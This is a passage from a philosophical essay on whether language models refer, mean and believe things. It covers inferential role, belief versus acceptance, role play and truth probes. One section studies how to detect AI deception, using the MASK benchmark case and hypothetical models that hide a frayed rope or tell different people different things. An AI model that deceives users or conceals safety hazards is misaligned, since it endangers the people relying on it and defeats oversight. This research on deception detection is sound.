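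If any of these views is right, matching a profile to the world can give the wrong answer. Suppose a model had learned about Peano only from Lucy's website. Its profile for "Peano" would contain inferences to "proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", a description that best fits Gödel. A researcher who took the belief to be about whoever made most of the profile true would report that the model had a true belief about Gödel, when it actually had a false belief about Peano. Poibeau makes a related point in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, that a model may refer successfully and still produce falsehoods, so explaining reference does not explain factuality.

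The weak point in these proposals is that borrowing a reference may require intending to. Kripke, whose work inspired the proposals, thought it did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark is not using it for the emperor. To refer to him, she must intend to use the name with the same reference as the person she heard it from. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very undemanding, perhaps no more than a general intention to belong to a linguistic community. They say they know of no clear argument that models can't have such an intention.

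### The case that model outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't have those intentions. To support the first claim, they describe Sita, who sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to mean that. But most people judge that what she said was false. So her intention, rather than the most sensible interpretation, determines what "bat" meant.

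They extend the claim from ambiguous words to all words, because any string of sounds or letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English. A speaker needs some intention, not necessarily conscious, to connect her words with one set of conventions. Sita has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, and she intends the animal if her concept of the animal led her to speak.

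On this account, a model could have an implicit intention if different internal states led it to write "bat" for the animal and for the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that this happens. They note that models break text into tokens by how often sequences of characters occur, so tokens need not be meaningful units. They also note that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector in both cases.

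The claim about vectors is true only of the input. As Arai and Tsugawa explain, older systems gave each word one fixed vector, whereas transformers, the kind of network behind current models, compute a vector for each word in its context. By the later layers, "bat" in a passage about caves has a different vector from "bat" in a passage about cricket. These two vectors are reasonable candidates for the role of Sita's two concepts, and a profile could show whether they play it. If they do, then after writing that a bat is stuck in the window, the model should recommend thick gloves and a wildlife charity in the cave context, and knocking the bat loose with a broom in the cricket context.

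Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that any set of vectors has infinitely many interpretations, so the vectors would still not determine which kind of bat either state represents. This is true, but it is equally true of the cells in Sita's brain. Something beyond the internal pattern of her concepts must connect them with bats, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye need to show that a model cannot have it. The causal and historical proposals are attempts to describe such a connection.

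The same point about context weakens one of their objections to Cappelen and Dever. They point out that millions of people are named Muhammad. If a model has one vector for the name, and that vector's dominant source is a famous boxer, then the model would be talking about the boxer when it tells some other Muhammad his credit score. But the model's state at that point in the conversation also depends on what the user has said about himself. Their deeper objection is that most effects do not represent their causes. Cappelen and Dever need to say what makes this effect a representation.

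Logical words should be the easiest case for inferential role, since "and" does not refer to anything. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models*, argue that models probably capture important aspects of meaning because meaning comes from conceptual role. A model might count as meaning conjunction by "and" if it infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers each of A and B from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a model may follow this pattern, but deny that doing so is enough for it to mean conjunction. An electronic AND-gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the 1 may stand for high voltage or for a bright lamp.

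Their objection is stronger than this example suggests, because it holds even if 1 and 0 must stand for truth and falsehood, in either order. The gate computes "and" if 1 stands for truth, but "or" if 1 stands for falsehood, because the output is then false only when both inputs are false. To tell which it computes, an observer has to know which outputs count as accepting a claim. If a model can act, its behaviour gives some evidence of this, since a model that accepts that a bridge is closed should avoid sending anyone across it.

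Piantadosi and Hill define conceptual role by the relations between a model's internal states, and they think meaning can be determined only by examining those states. A behavioural profile is indirect evidence of these relations, since two different internal arrangements might produce the same answers.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue against Lederman and Mahowald by imagining a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but a very different interpretation. If English* texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would learn the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that a model responds to the statistics of text and not to what anyone could understand by it.

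Texts in English and English* would be unlikely to have the same statistics, however. If "rain" meant sunshine in English*, people would stop writing that they had taken an umbrella because of the rain. The texts would stay the same only in special cases, such as a permutation that preserves the truth conditions of whole sentences, or a world that differs along with the meanings of the words, as Twin Earth does. A system can also respond to one thing by detecting another. A smoke alarm is sensitive to fires, even though a smoke machine can set it off, because in most buildings smoke comes from fires.

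Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that readers supply the meaning a model's text appears to have. If an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand in the shape of Sita's sentence, she could hardly help reading it, and she would do so by pretending that a competent English speaker had written it. They call the result "ersatz meaning" and accept that people can learn truths from it. If they are right, an inferential profile describes the beliefs of a speaker whom readers have made up. The profile might still predict the model's next answer very well, which is enough for someone who treats these beliefs as a useful fiction.

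### Brandom's answer to holism

Brandom denies that an individual's behaviour fixes content, so he can reply both to Fodor and Lepore and to the cases of matching profiles. He holds that two people who make different inferences can share a concept because the same inferential norms bind them both, and neither person's own behaviour determines those norms. Similarly, two tenants who sign copies of the same lease have the same obligations, even if one has read every clause and the other only the first page.

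If norms of use determine what a word means, Models A and B can mean the same thing by "dangerous" even though they disagree about whether rattling snakes are venomous, because the same norms govern the word for both. Speakers with matching inferential profiles can also mean different things. A child in Toronto and a child in Leeds may have said all the same things about boots so far, but only the Leeds child's word also applies to part of a car.

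Whiting points out in *Meaning holism and De Re Ascription* that this answer is unusual, because supporters and critics of inferential role theories typically agree that communication is possible only if some inferences fix meaning and others do not. Brandom relies instead on de re ascription, in which someone reports what a belief is about in her own terms rather than the believer's. Suppose model B outputs the claim that rattling snakes are safe to pick up. Model A, which takes these snakes to be venomous, can report that B believes of some venomous snakes that they are safe to pick up. B would reject that description, but A can use it to identify what B's claim is about and why to ignore the advice.

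Brandom's answer avoids holism by giving up the claim that a speaker's own behaviour fixes what the speaker means. Suppose competent speakers agree on 50 consequences of a bridge's closure, and a model draws 44 of them. On the dispositional theory, the six missing inferences help to make the model's concept of closure slightly different from ours. On Brandom's theory, the model has the same concept but has failed to draw six consequences it is committed to. On his theory, a profile can therefore show at most how well a model keeps the commitments that others hold it to.

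An audit needs a standard from outside the model's behaviour. If people disagree about whether a "closed" bridge is closed to cyclists, more prompts won't settle what the model's claim implies for a cyclist. The profile also can't determine which standard applies. A model that tells a driver in Leeds to clean the mud off his boot with shoe polish may be using the Canadian word correctly or the British word incorrectly, depending on whether it is taking part in a Canadian or a British conversation.

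*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies a similar audit to entitlement. It proposes annotating separately how strongly a text makes a claim and how well the text supports it. A reader will use an overstated claim as a premise for further conclusions, although the writer was not entitled to it. Readers face this gap between wording and support whether or not the model itself has undertaken any commitment.

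### Whether a model can be bound by norms

An audit of a model's commitments assumes that the model has some. Arai and Tsugawa favour an inferentialist reading of language models, as Havlík and Borg did before them. One of Arai and Tsugawa's reasons is that Brandom explains content through linguistic norms and gives these priority over mental content. An inferentialist can therefore leave open whether a model has intentions, unlike someone whose theory starts from what speakers intend. Arai and Tsugawa also reject truth-conditional semantics for models because it would imply that models produce language without meaning, which seems counterintuitive. This is a weak objection to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who accept the implication and use ersatz meaning to explain why it seems wrong.

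Arai and Tsugawa find a source of norms in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare responses and training then favours the kind they prefer. A separate reward model learns to score responses. For each comparison, its error is

−ln σ(r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ is its score for the response that people preferred, r₂ is its score for the other, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The error is about 0.69 when the scores are equal. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred response is ahead by 2 and rises to 2.13 when it is behind by 2. Engineers then train the language model to earn high scores without straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

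Training on comparisons between responses lets human judgments influence what the model infers, but each comparison records only which response a person preferred. The person may have preferred it because it was polite or because it avoided an arithmetic mistake. A teacher who tells a pupil "That doesn't follow", by contrast, identifies the faulty step. Comparing individual steps of reasoning would make the training more specific, but would still leave open whether the model is answerable for those steps or engineers are merely adjusting it.

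Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, argues that a language model's outputs only simulate assertion. He draws on Brandom's criticism of regularism, the attempt to explain following a rule as behaving in a regular way. A thing can conform to a pattern without being bound by a rule. When adults correct a child, they treat her as having undertaken a commitment that she must defend or withdraw. Sambrotta thinks that fine-tuning only calibrates a model to statistical patterns. He rejects the idea that models are partway to asserting, like young children, because he thinks models respond to norms about which words occur together and not to norms of inference.

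He also rejects the idea that a model asserts things on someone else's behalf, since usually no one vouches for its output. This seems less convincing when a business deploys the model. If an airline's chatbot promises a refund, the passenger will reasonably hold the airline to it. But that commitment is the airline's, so it doesn't help show that the model has commitments of its own.

Sambrotta argues that commitment is a social status, which depends on how participants in a practice treat one another, and that models lack it because of how they learn. These two claims do not fit together easily. If the status is social, how a system learns should matter only if it affects whether the system can take part. A description of a child's brain would also mention regularities but no norms.

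Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, avoids this difficulty by basing the criterion on a speaker's position in a social practice rather than on behaviour. On his account, undertaking a commitment means taking part in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and where you bear the consequences if they withdraw your entitlement. In conversations with language models, only the human holds such a position. People decide whether an output is correct, answer for its use, and give it whatever standing it has. A more capable model would not change this. Fenoglio applies the same reasoning to research on whether models can accurately report their own internal states. Even a reliable report would show only a causal link between the state and the words, and would not make the model answerable for them.

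Part of what Fenoglio describes already happens in conversation. A user can challenge a model's claim, the model can offer reasons or take the claim back, and the user can stop relying on it. Consequences for the model seem to be missing. But a company has no feelings to hurt and still bears consequences, because it has money and a reputation to lose. A law could conceivably give a long-running AI agent a public record and make it pay for false statements out of a deposit. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the standing they now lack.

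If they could, then when the law took effect, the agent's commitments would change but its inferences would not. A researcher who profiled the agent the day before and the day after would get the same results.

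## Telling belief from acceptance and role play

We can know what a model's claim is about without knowing whether the model believes it. Suppose a climbing centre asks a model to plan next month's sessions and tells it to assume that the old rope in the store is sound. The model books climbers onto the rope, lists it as working equipment and budgets nothing for a replacement. A model that believed the rope was sound would draw the same inferences. So would a model writing a story about a cheerful instructor, or one that knew the rope was frayed and was hiding this from the centre.

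### Belief and acceptance

In 1992 the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished believing a claim from accepting it, which means treating it as true for some purpose whether or not one believes it. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) applies his distinction to language models. A belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while what someone accepts can change with the practical stakes.

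For example, a climbing instructor who has just checked an old rope believes it is sound. She uses it to tie up the crash mats, but when a child is about to climb, she treats it as unsound and fetches a new one. She has learned nothing new about the rope since checking it, so her belief is presumably the same. People can also accept something they doubt, as when an accountant includes a grant in a budget despite doubting that it will arrive.

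Acceptance is a bigger problem for an inferential profile than supposition is. Someone who merely supposes that the grant will arrive works out what would follow and then stops. The accountant, who accepts that it will arrive, acts on it all afternoon without anyone reminding her, even though unprompted reliance was meant to be the sign of belief.

### Varying the stakes and the evidence

Friedman and Duede say that we can tell the two states apart by changing the evidence and the practical stakes, and checking whether the agent still takes the claim to be true. For a language model, a researcher could write four versions of one prompt. Each asks the model to equip a session with either the old rope or a new one from a locked cupboard. The versions differ in whether the rope has to tie up mats or hold a climber, and in whether an inspection note records the old rope as undamaged or as frayed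 at the core. The table gives invented figures for how often three models choose the old rope in a hundred runs.

| Model | Mats, undamaged | Climber, undamaged | Mats, frayed | Climber, frayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 96 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 96 | 7 | 93 | 4 |
| E | 96 | 95 | 94 | 95 |

Model C follows the inspection note whatever the rope is for, as we would expect if it believes what the note supports. Model D ignores the note and relies on the rope only when little can go wrong, which suggests acceptance. Neither the note nor the stakes affect model E's choice. It may be following an instruction or always choosing the first rope on the list, or it may believe so firmly that the rope is sound that one note isn't enough to change that belief. Stronger evidence, such as the rope snapping halfway through the session, would help separate these explanations.

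A sensible model might do something else, and use the old rope only for mats and only when it is undamaged. Its choices depend on the stakes, but this need not be acceptance. Suppose using the old rope saves one unit of effort, and a failure costs 2 units with mats and 1,000 with a climber. The old rope is worth using, on average, if

(probability of failure) × (cost of failure) < 1.

If the model puts the probability of failure at 0.03 for an undamaged rope, the left side is 0.06 for mats and 30 for a climber. If it puts the probability at 0.6 for a frayed rope, the left side is 1.2 even for mats. A degree of belief that depends only on the inspection therefore explains all four choices.

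The researcher should therefore also ask for the probability that the rope will fail in each version. If the model gives 3% for an undamaged rope whatever the job, the stakes affected its decision but not its belief. If it gives 3% for mats and 30% for a climber, there is reason to doubt that the answer expresses a belief, because the probability should depend only on the rope's condition. And if a model that gives a 3% chance of failure approves the rope for a climber because the prompt included an instruction to assume the rope was sound, it is acting on something it accepts, since its own degree of belief would not justify the risk.

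Mentioning a climber could distort the comparison in two ways. It may give the model evidence that the rope is good, because a climbing centre is unlikely to consider a bad rope for that job. It may also make the model less confident about everything, because models are trained to be cautious when someone could get hurt. To check for this general caution, the researcher could ask about an unrelated claim in the same prompt, such as whether the centre opens at nine. If the model's confidence in that claim also falls, its lower confidence about the rope may only reflect general caution.

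### Different beliefs in different contexts

The test assumes that a belief stays the same across contexts, which some philosophers deny. On the fragmentation view, which Friedman and Duede attribute to Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, a person can draw on different beliefs in different contexts. For example, someone may know that the clocks go forward on Sunday and say so when asked, but still miss her train that morning because the change didn't come to mind when she set her alarm.

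Inconsistency across tasks is hard to interpret. One model used an implanted inverse cube law of gravity in physics problems but rejected it when criticising a text. The model may have had a different belief for each task, accepted the law for the sake of the exercises without believing it, or had no settled view about gravity.

New evidence could help distinguish belief from acceptance. Suppose researchers include measurements of planetary orbits in the physics problems, and these measurements contradict the inverse cube law. A model that believes the law when solving the problems should start to doubt it there. A model that only accepts the law should keep using it but admit, when asked, that the measurements count against it.

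A researcher risks explaining every inconsistency by adding another fragment. She can guard against this by saying in advance which feature of a prompt calls up which belief. Suppose she thinks that asking the model to find mistakes makes it use the inverse square law again. She should then predict the same result for a new prompt about marking an exam, and give up the explanation if the prediction fails.

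Inconsistency doesn't show that a model has no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever's *Going Whole Hog* (2025) calls it a fallacy to infer from poor performance that a system lacks cognitive capacities, and points out that children often give irrelevant or invented answers. Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that a model whose verdict depends on the prompt makes different judgments at different times and has no stable belief on the matter. This description is reasonable, but a researcher who adopts it has to report the model's judgment in each context and can't use those judgments to predict what it will do in a new one.

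### Characters and lies

The same difficulty affects attempts to detect deception by AI systems. To test a deception detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and the right label depends on what the model believed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have such examples.

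Smith and colleagues take one case from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty. The prompt tells the model that it is a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House and that nobody else knows about a recent incident. The President then asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the person who wrote such a prompt probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher, a guess it rarely made about prompts from real users. MASK would count the reply to the President as dishonest, although Gemini may have been writing fiction.

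After a MASK prompt, telling Gemini that it could stop role playing and asking about itself almost always got it to give its real identity. But when a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, it usually kept claiming to be Qwen, although convincing evidence to the contrary or prompts resembling jailbreaks could change its answer. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the system prompt seems to have changed what Gemini believed about itself. Bratman's criteria give some support to this, since Gemini usually kept making the claim when told it could stop role playing, but could revise it in response to evidence. If Smith and colleagues are right, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said that it was Qwen.

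Role play also creates a problem for the rope test. A fictional instructor who sees a frayed core will throw the rope away, because characters respond to evidence inside their stories. A model writing her part could therefore produce the same figures as model C. The researcher also needs to ask a question from outside the story, such as whether the centre should really buy a new rope.

Lying is harder to detect, because a liar has a reason to give the same answer when someone asks her to be serious. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as though it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching the dog when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it is probably not thinking about what the owner believes. A researcher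 could similarly vary who asks the model about the rope. A model that believes the rope is sound should say so to everybody, while one that is deceiving the manager might tell a repair workshop about the fraying.

If a model tells different people different things, we still don't know which it believes. With a person, we could check what she says against what she does, such as which rope she trusts with her own weight. Smith and colleagues argue that a model in an ordinary conversation has no clear line between saying and acting. It only writes, so any action that might expose a false statement is another statement.

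They add that we usually work out an animal's beliefs from its actions and its goals. If a hungry dog runs to the kitchen, it probably thinks there is food there. We are often unsure of a language model's goals as well as its beliefs. A model that recommends the old rope may believe that it is sound and want to help, or believe that it is frayed and want to cause harm. Offering the model a bet does not give it a known goal because, as *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* points out, a model can't receive the money and might not care about it if it could.

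The argument is weaker for models that can operate software. If a model tells the manager that the rope is fine but quietly orders a replacement, the order is a good reason to think it believes the rope is frayed. Smith and colleagues agree that such settings may help, but warn that behaviour in them has many possible explanations. For instance, the model might order new ropes every spring, or it might think the whole climbing centre is a test.

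### Asserting a claim and denying that one believes it

The accountant can sensibly say "For the budget, the grant is coming, though I don't believe it," but not "The grant is coming, but I don't believe it." The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that the second kind of sentence is absurd even though it could well be true, since people often don't believe things that are true. The usual explanation is that asserting something means presenting yourself as believing it. A model that understood this would understand one difference between asserting a claim and merely going along with it.

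Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested how language models judge Moore's sentence, in which a speaker asserts something and then denies believing it. They used eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and Claude Haiku 5.5. From candidates generated by a language model, they chose 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each three endings: "but I don't believe that" (Moore's sentence), "but that's okay" and "but it isn't" (a contradiction). The models had to decide whether each sentence makes sense when a fictional woman called Robin sincerely says it. Except for Haiku when it reasoned first, the models ranked the sentences as people do, with "but that's okay" the most sensible, the contradiction the least, and Moore's sentence in between.

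Rewording Moore's sentence generally didn't make the models more likely to accept it, so they had not just memorised a string of words. They accepted it more often when what Robin was doing changed. In one version, a teacher asks her to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment of her own, and she says she doesn't believe it. This raised the models' acceptance rate by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned first and 40 when they didn't. The classroom setting had much less effect on sentences that Robin was not reading out, such as "It's my turn, but I don't believe that."

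Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models reached these judgments by reasoning about Robin's beliefs. They described twelve situations to each model and had it rate how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each one. Separately, they gave it a sentence and had it rate how likely each situation was. By Bayes' theorem, the two sets of ratings should be consistent. For example, if a model rates it impossible that Robin would say a sentence in some situation, it should rule out that situation when given that sentence.

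Most of the models failed to do so. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that something is true but still believes the opposite, like a visitor who has read the engineers' reports on a glass walkway and can't believe it is safe. Most models predicted that she would say it was unsafe, and would not say "It is safe, but I don't believe it." Yet when given that sentence, many of them accepted this situation as a possible explanation. Reasoning made such mismatches more common. With reasoning, the models in each family accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations they should have ruled out.

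The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and did not work out from Robin's beliefs what she could say. People might show a similar mismatch if they did both rating tasks, so the result does not show that models understand assertion less well than people do.

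The models were judging Robin's sentences, so the study doesn't show whether they believe their own assertions. It does undermine one possible sign of sincerity, which is that a model never writes sentences like "The rope is sound, but I don't believe it". Such a model may believe everything it asserts, or it may have learned that philosophers consider these sentences absurd.

### The same answers from a lookup table

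When behaviour leaves a question open, researchers can look inside the model. Smith and colleagues show why this might matter with a hypothetical program, which they compare to a machine Block described in 1981, that looks up a language model's answer to each prompt in an enormous table. The table has the same inferential profile as the model, but no state inside it produces more than one answer, and changing one entry changes only one answer. Some of the stored answers may be lies by any behavioural standard, yet nothing in the table distinguishes them from the honest ones.

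Nobody could build a lookup table with an answer for every possible prompt. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of twenty tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A system that answers well on a wide range of new prompts must therefore use a more compact method. So a broad profile is some evidence about what is inside the system, though the method need not involve anything like a belief.

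An interpretationist can reply that only the behaviour matters. Smith and colleagues take this view, and think an explicit internal representation might be sufficient for belief but isn't necessary. The table would then believe whatever the model believes, and many people will take that as a reason to reject the view. Smith and colleagues give a more ordinary example of behaviour with no single internal source. A chess program may often make a particular kind of attack, and an opponent can learn to expect it, even though the program has no component for that attack and runs a fresh search for each move.

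Interpretationism also limits how finely we can individuate beliefs. Smith and colleagues describe someone who gets to the office and says he left his keycard at home. He might believe it is in the bedroom, on some flat surface or in a coat pocket. Several of these beliefs may predict everything he does equally well, and there may be no further fact about which he has.

### Four standards for an internal belief

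Herrmann and Levinstein take a different approach in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They think that a model's behaviour is too limited to reveal stable beliefs, but that researchers can make up for this by reading and editing its activations. They look for an internal representation of truth, a pattern by which the model marks a sentence as true or false and which it then uses in deciding what to write. They propose four standards for calling such a pattern belief-like:

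- accuracy: it marks sentences correctly on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer;
- coherence: it treats different wordings of a claim alike, treats a claim and its negation as opposites, and works for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author";
- uniformity: it takes the same form for different subjects, such as cities and numbers;
- use: the model relies on it in producing text.

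Each standard is a matter of degree, and none is enough on its own. We can only test accuracy on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. Coherence is easier to test because we don't need to know the right answers. We don't know whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent representation shouldn't mark both "even" and "odd" as true. However, what most Westerners believe may be nearly as coherent as the truth.

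Use is the hardest to check. Researchers can push a model's activations from "true" towards "false" and see whether it gets worse at answering true-or-false questions. This works when they know the model's goals. Otherwise they can't say which change in the text to expect, because accurate beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, and the two will write different things.

### What truth probes have found

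Most of the evidence comes from probes. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, with impressive accuracy. Their statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had some training on other negated sentences. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would do about as badly. If it classified 80% of the plain statements correctly, it would classify only 20% of their negations correctly, or 50% of an equal mixture.

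Later researchers fixed much of this. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argue that sufficiently large models represent truth along a direction in activation space that generalises across datasets. They also argue that shifting activations along this direction can make a model treat true statements as false. Lennart Bürger and colleagues propose two directions, one that separates true from false for all statements and one that reverses when a statement is negated.

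A simplified calculation shows why the early probes could fail. Let g be the general direction and h the one that reverses. A true plain statement moves the activation by g + h, and a true negated statement moves it by g − h. False statements move it the opposite way in each case. A probe trained only on plain statements learns the direction g + h. It scores an activation by how far it extends in that direction, so its score for a true negated statement is proportional to

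(g − h) · (g + h) = |g|² − |h|².

If g and h have the same length, the score is zero for both true and false negated statements, so the probe can't distinguish them. If h is longer, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. Training on both affirmative and negated statements lets a probe pick out g.

These results make it more likely that models represent something close to truth, but they don't establish whether the representation is a belief. In their May 2026 survey, Friedman and Duede find no consensus on whether such models have beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open because they consider the evidence for stable dispositions to act inconclusive. Probes on implanted beliefs have the same limit, since they can show that a model marks a false claim as true but not how the model would use that claim.

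### Why a probe can miss acceptance

Chalmers argues that we need to know what claim a model represents and its attitude to that claim, as well as which concepts are active. "Kill" and "humans" could both be active when a model represents "Don't kill humans". The attitude matters because a model that represents a war may believe that one has started, want one to start, or merely be supposing it. He calls the project of finding both the claim and the attitude propositional interpretability. Its long-term goal is a "thought log" that would record, for example, that a model playing chess has the goal of winning and judges with a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win.

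Existing methods fall well short of this. In one study that Chalmers describes, Jiahai Feng and colleagues used one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to match names to countries. Together the probes could recover claims such as that Greg lives in Italy. But the method works only for kinds of claim that the researchers chose beforehand, and it doesn't distinguish believing that Greg lives in Italy from supposing it. A model's written reasoning often includes words that indicate the attitude, such as "suppose" or "my goal is", but Chalmers notes that such reasoning can be an incomplete or inaccurate account of what led to the answer.

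Friedman and Duede think that probes are too coarse to separate belief from acceptance. A model's representation of a claim it accepts can influence what it writes, appear in many domains, and fit reasonably well with its other representations, and it may also mark the claim as true. The accepted claim would then do well on all of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. The labels used to train a probe indicate only whether a sentence is true, so the training does not teach the probe to distinguish believing that a rope is sound from treating it as sound for an afternoon.

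They conclude that interpretability research has to start from behaviour across varied contexts, and they illustrate this with an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish produce electrical fields that help them find objects in the dark. Researchers had mapped how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals were mainly communication, and that prey produce much narrower ones. When they then applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

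This is a good argument against relying on today's truth probes alone, but it doesn't show that internal evidence can never separate the two attitudes. A researcher could run the rope test on thousands of claims, label each claim by whether the model follows the evidence or the stakes, and train a probe on the labels. If the probe then predicted the model's behaviour with new claims, it would be detecting something relevant to the attitude. Friedman and Duede do not rule this out, but they say that how to build such a dataset is itself a research question. The probe would still inherit any mistakes in the behavioural test. For example, if a lying model had passed the test as a believer, its lies would be mislabelled in the training data.

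### What the internal state represents

Even a perfect detector of belief would not settle which belief it had detected. A probe can detect only what its designers look for, and their choice of concepts can greatly affect the results. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes could tell from its activations whether a square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Friedman and Duede point out that the results change greatly if researchers classify the squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A truth probe could similarly be tracking what experts widely believe rather than truth.

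Methods that derive the categories from the model's own activations have a similar problem. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic broke down the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of units and found one that was active for text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Chalmers, other bridges could activate it too, so it might represent the Golden Gate Bridge and sometimes misfire, or represent something broader. When the researchers amplified the unit, Claude kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge in particular, which favours the narrower interpretation. But this evidence is about the unit's effects on the rest of the system.

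Chalmers says most theories of what gives a mental state its content appeal to the information the state carries, how the system uses that state, or both. Inferential-role theories appeal to use. He reports that appealing to information seems to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, where appealing to use works better but often leaves the content partly undetermined.

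Suppose researchers find an internal state that becomes active when a model reads that a rope is sound. The state also carries information about whether a rope has passed inspection, since most texts that mention one mention the other. To decide which of the two it represents, the researchers could activate the state and tell the model that no inspector has seen the rope. If the model still predicts that the rope will hold, they have reason to say that the state represents soundness. In saying so, they assume that the inference from "sound" to "will hold" helps determine what the state represents.

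Another model might have a very similar state but believe that sunlight weakens every rope, even those that look sound, so it infers "will hold" only for ropes kept indoors. Either the two states differ in content, or the models share the same concept of a sound rope and disagree about sunlight. Comparing the activations in detail would reveal more of each state's causes and effects, but the researchers would still have to decide which of those causes and effects determine its content.
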